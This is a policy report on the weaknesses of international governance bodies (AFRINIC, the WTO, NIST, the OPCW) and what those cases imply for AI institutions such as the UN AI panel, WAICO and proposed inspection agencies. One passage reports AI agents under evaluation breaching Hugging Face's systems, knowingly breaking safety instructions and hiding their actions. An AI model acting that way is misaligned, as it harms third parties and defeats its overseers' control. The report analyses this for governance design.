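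The pressure may spread to the Americas, where the United States government has proposed ending its funding of the Pan American Health Organization, the WHO's regional partner (Samantaroy, 2026, *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security*).

AFRINIC's funding was safer than the WHO's, because its fees came from so many members that none could have hurt it much by refusing to pay. A treaty body could copy this by charging the companies that use its services and limiting any one payer's share, although those companies may also want influence over it.

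### Years to ratify and longer to amend

A treaty takes effect only after enough states have ratified it, usually through their parliaments.

| Treaty or amendment | States agreed the text | In force |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | October 1956 | July 1957 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not yet |
| Amendment to enlarge the IAEA's board | October 1999 | Not by 2025 |
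| Amendment to the WTO's intellectual property agreement | December 2005 | January 2017 |
| WTO agreement on fisheries subsidies | June 2022 | September 2025 |

A treaty can enter into force quickly if the major powers want it. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the IAEA, and its treaty took nine months. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, must be ratified by 44 named states, and several have refused, so its organisation in Vienna has operated provisionally for three decades.

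Amendments can be worse, because states content with the old text have no reason to hurry. Under the IAEA's 1959 agreement on immunity, a third of the parties must ask for a change, the board must approve it, and each state must then accept it separately. States that have not accepted it remain under the old version. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) points out that the amended WTO agreement on intellectual property applied in Côte d'Ivoire but not in neighbouring Ghana. Such inconsistency is a nuisance in trade law, but it would make a register that must be the same everywhere unworkable.

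The founders can avoid some of this by putting only the body's purpose, immunity and funding in the treaty and leaving technical rules to its staff and committees. Private bodies aren't always faster. The regional registries, for example, had apparently not adopted their new governance document three years after starting work on it.

The WTO's members could change the rules on appeals without national ratification, because amendments to the dispute rules take effect as soon as the ministers approve them. But approval requires consensus, so the United States could also block a rule change that would let members appoint the Appellate Body by majority vote.

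## Where existing and proposed international AI bodies are exposed

No worldwide body can order an AI company to admit inspectors or hold back a model. The bodies that exist in late 2026 write reports, hold meetings, compare test methods or draft standards. They hold little worth stealing, so they are vulnerable mainly through their budgets, their appointments and the wording of their documents. Some proposed bodies would hold secret models or decide which countries may trade in AI, which would make them targets for theft and lawsuits.

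### The UN's scientific panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN group of 40 experts. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel the job of summarising existing research each year and limits it to civilian uses of AI. The Panel does not test models, so it does not need the secret files a testing agency would hold, but an interested party would want to influence its conclusions.

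The Secretary-General proposes the Panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Assembly had adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 it voted on the list of members. The United Nations recorded 117 countries in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against. Of the 193 member states, 72 did not vote. An American diplomat called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The objection did not block the appointments because the Assembly could decide by majority.

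All 40 Panel members' terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution does not let members stay on until the Assembly appoints successors, so the Panel would have no members if the Assembly were late. The resolution also does not set a quorum or provide for replacing a member who resigns. A deliberate blockade of appointments is unlikely while most governments support the Panel, but the Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at a review of UN digital policy in the session that begins in September 2027.

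The Panel also has no budget of its own. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invites states, companies and foundations to make donations, which must be public. The Panel therefore has no reserve for a creditor to freeze, and the UN's immunity would protect any reserve it did have. But it depends on staff lent by other UN offices, which compete for work and money.

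That competition worried the governments that negotiated the resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, took part in the talks on behalf of 134 developing countries. He writes that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide the secretariat and preferred to draw more widely on the UN's agencies. The UN says the office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. It also says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings do not need UN approval.

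Governments could not agree on detailed working rules for the AI panel, so the resolution includes no procedure for making them. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that sets the rules and approves summaries. Oweke's bloc wanted governments to have a similar link with the AI panel, but richer countries opposed it. As a result, the AI panel is harder for governments to control and much faster. Its first report took three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), whereas the climate panel's assessments take six or seven years. But long plenary reviews catch errors, and Oweke notes that the AI panel's shorter thematic briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports.

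Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The resolution allows at most two members with the same affiliation and requires all members to disclose conflicts of interest, but does not require the disclosures to be public. The four cannot outvote the other 36, but they may have disproportionate influence on questions about their employers' unpublished work, because the other members would have to rely on them, as NIST relied on the National Security Agency.

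### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It alternates between Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

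The Dialogue makes no binding decisions, so a lawsuit or veto could block little. Its most contested product will probably come from the second session, in New York in 2027, where the co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Those understandings will feed into the 2027 review, which may also reconsider the Panel and the Dialogue. A government that disliked both bodies could achieve more in that review than by disrupting a meeting.

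### National institutes and their network

The people who test unreleased models for governments work in national institutes. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

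The network is not based on a treaty, and its members are offices of their own governments. It has no accounts for a court to freeze, and its members can go on testing if it stops meeting. But each government can change its institute's direction without the other members' consent. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved its focus towards crime and national security. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose mandate puts less emphasis on safety and more on American competitiveness and foreign models.

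The American centre is part of NIST, the agency that approved the random-number generator with the possible trapdoor. In August 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, so a company unhappy with the centre's findings could decline to renew them and end its access to the company's models.

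### The committees writing AI standards

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act those standards cover. The committee writing them, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two non-profit associations under Belgian law. Like AFRINIC, both associations are subject to the ordinary courts of their host country.

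Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. That share is unsurprising in a standards committee and does not prove capture, since the experts take part through national delegations and the national standards bodies vote on the finished texts. The EU also tightened its rules in 2022 to let only national standards bodies take the main decisions on standards that the European Commission requests. This guards against companies voting directly, but they can still try to influence a national body, as Microsoft's partners did in Sweden.

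Companies can also benefit from delay. The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, and the committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted shortcuts, including a small group to finish the late drafts and permission to skip the final vote on a draft that national bodies had approved earlier. The next month the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Such delays can happen without sabotage, but a participant who preferred no rules would gain by raising more objections.

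The worldwide counterpart is SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and the IEC whose secretariat is at the American National Standards Institute. It belongs to JTC 1, the committee that handled Microsoft's document format, and countries vote there in the same way. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Private firms, rather than ISO, check compliance and sell the certificates, so a company can choose a lenient certifier unless its customers insist on an accredited one.

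### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026), and Caixin Global (2026) reports that it operates outside the UN system. Eight more countries had joined by August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. SESEC's list of 37 countries includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU member.

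The agreement gives WAICO a Secretariat and a Council of member states, which takes the decisions. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 of them could pass a decision. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who reviewed the agreement article by article, calculates 13 rather than 14. With 37 members, 25 would make a quorum and 17 of them could pass a decision.

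A single state therefore cannot paralyse WAICO the way the United States paralysed the WTO's appeals court. Thirteen of the 37 members would have to stay away together to deny the Council a quorum.

The more immediate risk is that the organisation could start work after only three ratifications. Two of the three members would then make a quorum. Magliveras warns that a decision could pass with one vote in favour, which is true only if the other member present abstains, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. He is right that such a small membership would defeat the purpose of an international organisation. Early members could also write the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before later members had a vote.

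WAICO's member states will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes. WAICO can also earn income from projects and take money from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes, but neither condition limits how much one donor can give. A company that wanted to sell AI systems to the members would have an obvious reason to donate, because WAICO's functions include matching suppliers with countries that need AI and aligning technical standards.

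SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead its members to adopt Chinese-led standards. SESEC works for European interests that compete with those standards, but the question is fair because China devised WAICO and hosts it. WAICO's leadership was still unsettled in August. The Council is to elect its chairperson at an annual plenary session, with attention to geographical balance, but the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. A member can leave on a year's notice but must still pay what it owes. The World Health Organization could not enforce such a duty against the United States.

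| Body | Legal form | Seat | Money | Who chooses its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Part of the UN | None of its own | UN resources, public donations | Its 40 members elect the co-chairs |
| Global Dialogue | UN meeting | Alternates between Geneva and New York | UN resources, public donations | President of the General Assembly |
| Network of institutes | Informal group of government offices | None | National budgets | Each government, for its own institute |
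| JTC 21 | Committee of two Belgian non-profits | Brussels | Standards bodies and the participants' employers | CEN and CENELEC |
| SC 42 | Subcommittee of ISO and the IEC | Geneva, with an American secretariat | Standards bodies and the participants' employers | Its parent committee, JTC 1 |
| WAICO | Treaty organisation | Shanghai | State contributions, gifts, project income | Its Council |

### What a stronger body would hold

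A body that tested or licensed models would need things that these organisations mostly do without.

| Asset | Who might want it | What its misuse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Rival companies, states, criminals | Let the thief run the model without the developer's safeguards |
| Secret test questions | Developers awaiting a test | Let a dangerous model pass |
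| Unpatched software vulnerabilities that a model has found | Spies, criminals | Open other people's systems until they install a fix |
| A register of AI chips | Smugglers, military planners | Reveal where computing power is, or hide it behind false entries |
| The power to certify | Anyone who sells AI | Decide who may enter a market |

AFRINIC could take back a stolen block of internet addresses by deleting its registry entry, but an agency could not reclaim a stolen copy of model weights, which would work wherever someone had the computers to run them. The agency might not find out about the theft, since the original would still be in place.

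Insiders already take this kind of material from companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the computer systems on which Google trains its models. Prosecutors said Ding copied the information into a notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, while running a start-up in China. Google is rich and has a large security staff, but it discovered the uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months after they began, and a new agency with borrowed employees might well do worse.

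Trusted outsiders are a risk too. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. An evaluator would have similar access to many companies' models at once.

AI models can also be intruders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the incident, which the Panel published unedited because world leaders were meeting in New York. The Panel attributes the breach to three conditions: a goal that the agents should not have had, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It sees the neglect of basic security as the immediate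 lesson, but it is more concerned that current training can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

The incident matters to any future testing body because it happened during an evaluation. An inspectorate that ran dangerous models to measure them could cause a breach as well as suffer one, and the victim might be an unconnected company in another country. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it doubts that safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

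### An inspection agency

In a short post in May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, suggested that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. The agency would cover projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company released a model. The post did not cover how the agency would choose its leaders, guard its secrets or answer lawsuits.

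The IAEA's rules and practice address some of these questions. Its statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments or reveal industrial secrets. Its board appoints the director general for four years, with the approval of a conference of all member states. When Yukiya Amano died in office in July 2019, the board named an acting head within a week, and a permanent successor took over that December. Elected bodies often fail to provide for replacing a leader quickly, and AFRINIC went years without a chief executive.

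Inspection also gives states a reason to recruit the inspectors. In the 1990s a UN commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. The Security Council replaced the commission at the end of that year. Iraq had obstructed it for years and had its own motives for complaining, but the reports damaged a body whose work depended on seeming neutral. AI inspectors would be more tempting to recruit, because the laboratories they visited would hold the models that a rival state most wanted to copy.

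### A joint laboratory

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and similar work would be banned everywhere else. The proposal calls for a highly secure facility, which MAGIC would need because the most valuable targets for theft would all be in one place.

Urenco, the uranium enrichment programme that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in the early 1970s, offers a warning for international AI bodies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors and obtained centrifuge designs there, which he later used in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, years after the designs had gone abroad, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because of a procedural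 error.

Khan got access to Urenco's secrets through a job with a contractor. A joint laboratory would have many such contractors, and its member states would expect jobs for their own citizens. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that is the usual model for scientific cooperation, avoids much of this danger because its founding convention requires it to publish its results. MAGIC could not publish its models. MAGIC would also do the only permitted research of its kind, including research on safety, so a court order, a budget dispute or a walkout by one large member would stop all of it.

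### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter arrangement in 2023. An International AI Organization would certify that a country's regulation of AI met international standards, and leave national regulators to check companies. Member states would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which an international agency audits how well states oversee their airlines.

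The proposal focuses on giving states a reason to join rather than on protecting the organisation. The risk of theft would be low, because the weights and test results could stay with companies and national regulators. But a certificate could be worth billions to a country that exports software or cars, which would make the organisation a target for capture. A vote on certifying a large member would come under the same kind of pressure that removed José Bustani from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, while refusing to certify a small country would be much easier.

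An excluded state could also challenge the import ban at the World Trade Organization. If it won, the country that imposed the ban could appeal to the WTO's appeals court, which has no judges, and keep the ban in place. The AI organisation's main sanction would therefore be hard to strike down, even where it was unjust.

### Private evaluators

Some proposals would leave testing to private firms under government licence. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This approach brings in expertise that governments struggle to hire, but it makes the certificate valuable mainly as legal protection, so a developer that pays for one has reason to look for the least demanding certifier.

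Secret tests cost money, and the companies with the most to spend are those whose models will be tested. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch AI held back some problems to check the scores independently. There was no proof that OpenAI trained on the questions, but outsiders who compared OpenAI's scores with its rivals' had not known about the arrangement.

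A private certifier can also collapse quickly. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine sites. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and the Dutch government, which had relied on its certificates for public services, took control of its operations. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. Its business depended entirely on other people trusting its signature, as a licensed AI evaluator's would.

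### Recent treaties

Magliveras thinks the UN's present AI initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and finds no discussion of a treaty there. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect. According to Magliveras, fewer than half the eligible states had signed by August 2026 and none had ratified. The convention would create a conference of its parties but no inspectorate, so insiders would have little to steal.

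The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban the largest training runs and require owners of all but small clusters of advanced chips to declare them and keep them in monitored facilities. Enforcing it would need a register of chips across most of the world, and that register would be more sensitive than AFRINIC's. Ron Guilmette could find what AFRINIC had missed because the WHOIS database is public. States would probably insist on keeping a chip register secret, so no outsider could do the same.

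### Who may evaluate a model and who may block it

Governments do not agree on who should have these powers. The American diplomat who opposed the UN panel added that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". In the same debate Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, called for comprehensive international frameworks that would give developing countries a fair say. WAICO gives some of them a forum, but its functions include no power to test or stop a model.

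The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating such a power across borders. From August 2026, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, require access to it, including its source code, and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The company can challenge that order in the EU's courts and ask them to suspend it, so a judge could decide whether the model stays on sale during the case.

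The effect of paralysis depends largely on whether companies need an authority's approval before release or the authority must act afterwards. If they need approval first, paralysis keeps models off the market, and developers would want the authority working again. If the authority must act afterwards, models stay on sale, and a developer under investigation would benefit from every month without a quorum, as Cloud Innovation did while AFRINIC could not take its addresses back.

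The authority may also have to prove that a model is dangerous, which would be difficult. The Panel warned in its preliminary report, covered by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that policymakers need evidence to act but may be too late by the time it is clear. But if the authority could block a model on suspicion alone, a company would have a strong reason to capture it, because the company could then keep a competitor's product off the market, as McDonnell & Miller used a letter about boilers to do.

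## What the cases have in common and what they imply for AI bodies

The organisations in these cases had different founders and different enemies, but they failed in a few recurring ways.

| Case | At stake | Way in | Rule that failed | Lasted | Did service continue? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFRINIC theft | Addresses worth tens of millions of dollars | A hostmaster's access | One person could apparently create and edit records | At least six years | Yes | An FBI request to a court |
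| AFRINIC account freeze | Its cash | A claim no court had examined | Freeze first, hear the debtor later | 84 days | Yes, with donations | A flaw in the claimant's paperwork |
| AFRINIC without a board | Control of the registry | Injunctions against elections | Terms ended without successors | Nearly three years | Mostly, but no new addresses for eight months | A court-supervised online election |
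| ICANN and .web | A $135 million domain | Reviews of ICANN's decisions | The board could put off a ruling | Ten years | Yes, but .web stayed closed | A private settlement |
| ASME letter | A market for boiler parts | An "unofficial" reply | One volunteer could answer for the society | 14 months | Yes | The victim's complaint |
| NFPA vote | Approval of plastic conduit | 230 recruits | New members could vote after 30 days | Four to seven years | Yes | Later approvals |
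| Swedish vote on OOXML | Sweden's vote at ISO | Over 20 late joiners | Any company could join and vote | Three days | Yes | Cancellation, because one company voted twice |
| NIST random numbers | Secrecy of encrypted data | The NSA's expertise | No independent check on the design | Seven years | Yes | Newspaper reports |
| OPCW dismissal | The director-general's post | Fear of losing American dues | No protection for a fixed term | A few months | Yes | Nothing, though a tribunal later awarded damages |
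| WTO appeals | Binding trade rulings | Refusal to approve judges | Any member could block an appointment | Since December 2019 | Panels yes, appeals no | Nothing yet |

Service usually continued, which was good for users but also helped the failures last. If AFRINIC's database had gone offline, ICANN and African governments would probably have acted within days. Amin Dayekh, a network engineer writing for CircleID, proposes a governance stress test to catch such failures earlier.

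Outsiders did the most to end these failures. The FBI exposed the theft at AFRINIC, newspaper reports forced NIST to act, and ASME corrected its letter only after Hydrolevel complained. The main exception was the Swedish institute, which cancelled its own vote.

Influence was also cheap compared with what it was worth. The steel companies spent a little over $100,000 on packing the NFPA meeting, and a jury put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million. Cloud Innovation paid AFRINIC about $10,000 a year for addresses that could earn it $12.6 million. The gap would be much larger at an AI body that decided which models could go on sale.

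AFRINIC fared worst because it combined four weaknesses. It held something valuable under a vague contract, answered to the courts of one country, kept its money in banks there, and could not refill its board without an election. Barhoumi and colleagues concluded from interviews with nine of the 72 people they approached that AFRINIC's legal exposure was "necessary but not sufficient" for the crisis, and that earlier corruption and badly drafted bylaws let outsiders exploit it. The sample is small, and at least one interviewee had inside knowledge of AFRINIC and may have favoured one side. But AFRINIC's own audit had already confirmed the theft, and its constitution failed in 2022.

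Capture and paralysis call for opposite remedies. Extra votes and reviews hinder a party that has captured a body, because it needs the body to keep making decisions, but they give a party that gains from paralysis more places to block those decisions. The WTO's consensus rule prevents a bloc of countries from choosing the judges, but it also lets one country leave the court without judges by blocking appointments. The best compromise is probably to make it easy for a body to do what it needs to keep running, such as paying staff and holding elections, and harder for it to change anyone's rights.

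Eight more specific rules follow from the cases. The evidence for most of them comes from one or two organisations, and AI governance researchers have so far mostly proposed institutions rather than tested them.

### Split access, tamper-evident logs and outside audits

If every change to a register needs two people, a dishonest hostmaster cannot act alone. A tamper-evident log also makes it hard to hide what happened. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the hash in the next one. If the registry sends the latest hash to an outsider every day, its staff cannot secretly rewrite the whole log.

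This has been tried on a large scale with website certificates. After the break-in at DigiNotar, Google engineers developed public logs for these certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that are missing from the logs. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

A log preserves false entries along with true ones, so somebody still has to compare it with the requests and payments behind it, which apparently nobody did at AFRINIC. An outside auditor should do this on a schedule that the body's leaders cannot easily change. In May 2026 ICANN's board approved a bylaw amendment that would temporarily affect the timing of four regular reviews, including those on accountability and security. According to the NRO's *Notice to the RIR Community* (2026), the registries' organisation within ICANN then received a request to consider seeking the amendment's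 rejection through the Empowered Community.

Double approval takes staff time, and two insiders can still collude. The more serious objection for AI is that logs can reveal that a model was stolen but cannot undo the theft. An AI inspectorate would gain more from never holding the weights than from these controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies in which only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

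### Limited immunity with binding arbitration

A headquarters agreement could protect a body's accounts, register and elections from court orders while leaving ordinary disputes, such as those over rent and road accidents, to the courts. Members with a grievance would go to arbitrators whose awards national courts enforce. Cloud Innovation could then have challenged its termination without stopping AFRINIC's payroll.

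The registries have not gone this far. The NRO's recommended rules do not require a registry to have immunity. AFRINIC has left the dispute resolution clause in its draft constitution blank while it waits for legal advice.

Negotiating with a host government takes time, and the body then depends on that government's goodwill. Arbitration is also expensive. The first review of .web cost about $1.2 million, more than a small network operator could risk.

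The best argument against immunity is that a court may be the only body able to rescue a failed institution. BTW Media, Lu's site, points out that a court officer can organise elections, preserve a registry's value and protect its staff. The site has reasons to defend the receivership, but AFRINIC's present board was elected partly because of a court-appointed receiver. Immunity would have stopped the injunctions that emptied the old board. But if the directors had all resigned, nobody could have ordered an election, so immunity is safe only with a rule for refilling the board.

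### Directors who stay until replaced, or a neutral appointing authority

The WTO offers an unusually clean comparison, because the same treaty governs its panels and its Appellate Body. If two countries in a dispute cannot agree within 20 days on who should sit on a panel, either can ask the WTO's director-general to appoint the members. Nobody has the power to fill seats on the Appellate Body this way. The United States has kept the Appellate Body empty for years, while panels have continued to hear cases, including some against the United States.

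ICANN uses a simpler method and keeps directors in office until their successors are ready. This gives directors who want to keep their seats a reason to delay the election, a danger the Mauritian judges raised in Eshun's case. A charter could let directors stay for up to a year and then have a neutral authority appoint replacements. That authority might also become a target for capture, but a less attractive one than the board, because it would have no say in ordinary decisions.

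AFRINIC's draft constitution goes part of the way:

- If too few directors remain for a quorum, those left count as a quorum, but only for organising an election and matters incidental to it.
- If the nomination committee finds no eligible candidate for a seat, the director whose term is ending stays until the next election.

Neither clause covers an election that a court has forbidden, which was the problem in 2022, and neither helps if no directors are left. The clauses might still have given the three directors who remained that November a better claim to speak for the company in court, because hiring lawyers to contest the injunction was arguably incidental to holding an election.

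The draft would also stagger directors' terms, so that blocking one election would leave most of the board in place. All eight elected seats should come up together in 2028. The three candidates with the most votes would serve three years, the next three two years, and the last two one year. APNIC, a registry that did not fail, is also adjusting its rotation, and its *Supporting Information* (2026) describes electing its seven council members in groups of three, two and two.

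AFRINIC's plan has a flaw that, read literally, would exclude everyone in AFRINIC's own region from the nomination committee in 2028. The plan bars anyone domiciled in a region whose seat is up for election, and all six African regions will have a seat up that year. The receiver faced a similar problem in 2025.

There is still time to fix this because, according to AFRINIC (2026), the draft must pass an outside legal review and win the board's approval before a special members' meeting considers it. Emmanuel Vitus wrote in CircleID that he declined to propose changes during the first consultation because a registry that rewrites its rules in a crisis may make emergency arrangements permanent. He now broadly supports the draft. A new AI body could avoid having to rewrite its rules in a crisis by settling them before it has any opponents.

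A valid board makes other gaps easier to fill. After the 2025 election, AFRINIC's directors set up an interim management committee, with the receiver's consent, to run the company until they could appoint a chief executive.

### Reserves in more than one country

AFRINIC spent $4.1 million in 2021, so its running expenses over an 84-day freeze would have been about $940,000, or roughly 15% of its strategic reserve. It had enough money to cover those expenses several times over, but a Mauritian judge could block all of it.

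A foreign bank account might not have solved the problem, because a Mauritian court could have ordered AFRINIC to bring the money home, and a receiver could have claimed it. Money held by independent trustees abroad would be harder for a court or receiver to reach, especially if the trust allowed them to pay only for salaries, computer systems and lawyers, and only after a freeze.

This ties up money and adds trustees' fees, and creditors could fairly complain that the body is hiding its assets. Publishing the terms and limiting the trust to about six months' expenses would answer most of that complaint, since the courts could still reach the rest of the money. The registries' recommended rules do not require reserves abroad.

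### Data escrow and a rehearsed successor

ICANN already applies this rule to domain names. Companies that run generic domains must regularly deposit their data with an independent escrow agent, and ICANN keeps emergency operators under contract. In December 2017, one of these operators took over .wed after its registry failed.

Address registries would be harder to hand over to another operator. CADE's *NRO Publishes Preliminary Assessment on RIR Governance Reforms* warns that this would require complex technical and legal coordination, because an emergency operator would have to keep routing certificates and reverse DNS working.

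BTW Media's *The NRO's AFRINIC contingency plan and the missing operator consent* raises a stronger objection, that holding a backup does not by itself give anyone authority to alter records, revoke certificates, collect fees, take over contracts or settle disputes. Procedures from 2024 let ICANN and the other registries name an emergency provider for a registry that they cannot restore, but did not yet cover formal derecognition and transition. The objection is sound even though it comes from an interested party. The simplest solution would be for members to accept a temporary successor, with listed powers, in the contracts they sign when they join.

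Most organisations do not find the gaps in a handover plan until they use it. The NRO's recommended rules call for a public review after an emergency operator has finished but do not explicitly require a rehearsal beforehand.

Escrow also creates another copy to steal. That hardly matters for an address register, which is mostly public, but putting model weights in escrow would be reckless. An AI body could put its methods, past findings and list of certificates in escrow and leave the weights with the developers.

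### Verified votes and caps on affiliated members

AFRINIC's draft constitution would require anyone using a power of attorney to submit it 14 days before a meeting, and AFRINIC could refuse it until it had verified the document. This should stop forgeries. But the draft sets no limit on how many resource members one person may represent, so someone could still collect or buy hundreds of genuine authorisations.

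A cap on the votes of linked members would make this harder. If NFPA had allowed each group of related companies ten votes in 1980, Allied's 155 recruits would have counted as 10, and the plastic conduit proposal would have passed 390 to 249 instead of failing 390 to 394.

The steel companies could have responded by recruiting people with no formal link to them. In its *BC Comment on The Second Draft of the RIR Governance Document* (2025), the ICANN Business Constituency similarly warned that the draft's definition of control did not adequately prevent influence through affiliates or proxies. The recommended text covers control "by contract, or otherwise", which might include someone who holds many powers of attorney, but an auditor would still have to prove the connection. According to the NRO, other commenters wanted a safeguard against members from one country or affiliated group triggering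 a registry's derecognition, but the recommended text contains none.

Caps can also be unfair to honest members. A telecoms group with networks in 15 countries has 15 sets of customers and might reasonably want a vote for each network.

### An outside party with agreed standing

CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived* welcomes ICANN's entry into the winding-up case in May 2026 and argues that AFRINIC's collapse would never be just a matter of local company law. But ICANN had to wait until AFRINIC's opponent started a case that ICANN could join.

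A charter could name an outside party in advance and list what it may request. The list might include an order to hold an election, protection for the register and the appointment of an emergency operator. The California attorney general's letter about .org suggests that such a party may not need to sue.

The outside party will have its own interests and may go too far, as the Internet Governance Project thought ICANN did in 2025. A short list of permitted requests would reduce that danger. The list above, for example, would not have included ICANN's attempt to replace the nomination committee.

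### A narrow mandate

Every discretionary decision gives somebody a reason to sue or lobby. Lu argues that registries should only keep records. He would benefit if they did, but his argument has some merit, because AFRINIC's dispute with his company began when the registry questioned how the company was using its addresses.

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to impose them. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers therefore have less to gain from capturing the board or taking it to court.

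An AI body could similarly measure what models can do and let governments decide whether to restrict them, though governments might then ignore its findings. Even with this narrow mandate, the body would have to make some contested choices, such as which dangers to test for.

### Four shocks to two imaginary AI bodies

Suppose a treaty agency and a private certifier adopt these rules as far as their legal forms allow. The agency inspects AI developers and data centres. It resembles the result of the five-phase plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which starts with testing by national institutes and ends with trial inspections for tampering with the monitoring features on AI chips. The certifier works under a government licence and audits developers for a fee.

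| Shock | Treaty agency | Private certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Staff copy model weights | Split access helps, but immunity may delay prosecution | Split access helps, but lost trust may close the firm |
| A refused developer sues and freezes funds | Immunity and arbitration hold | Reserves abroad buy time |
| A state blocks appointments | An appointing authority holds until the state stops cooperating | The board is safe, but the licence is not |
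| A committee is packed | Caps hardly work on states | Caps work on companies, less well on consultants |

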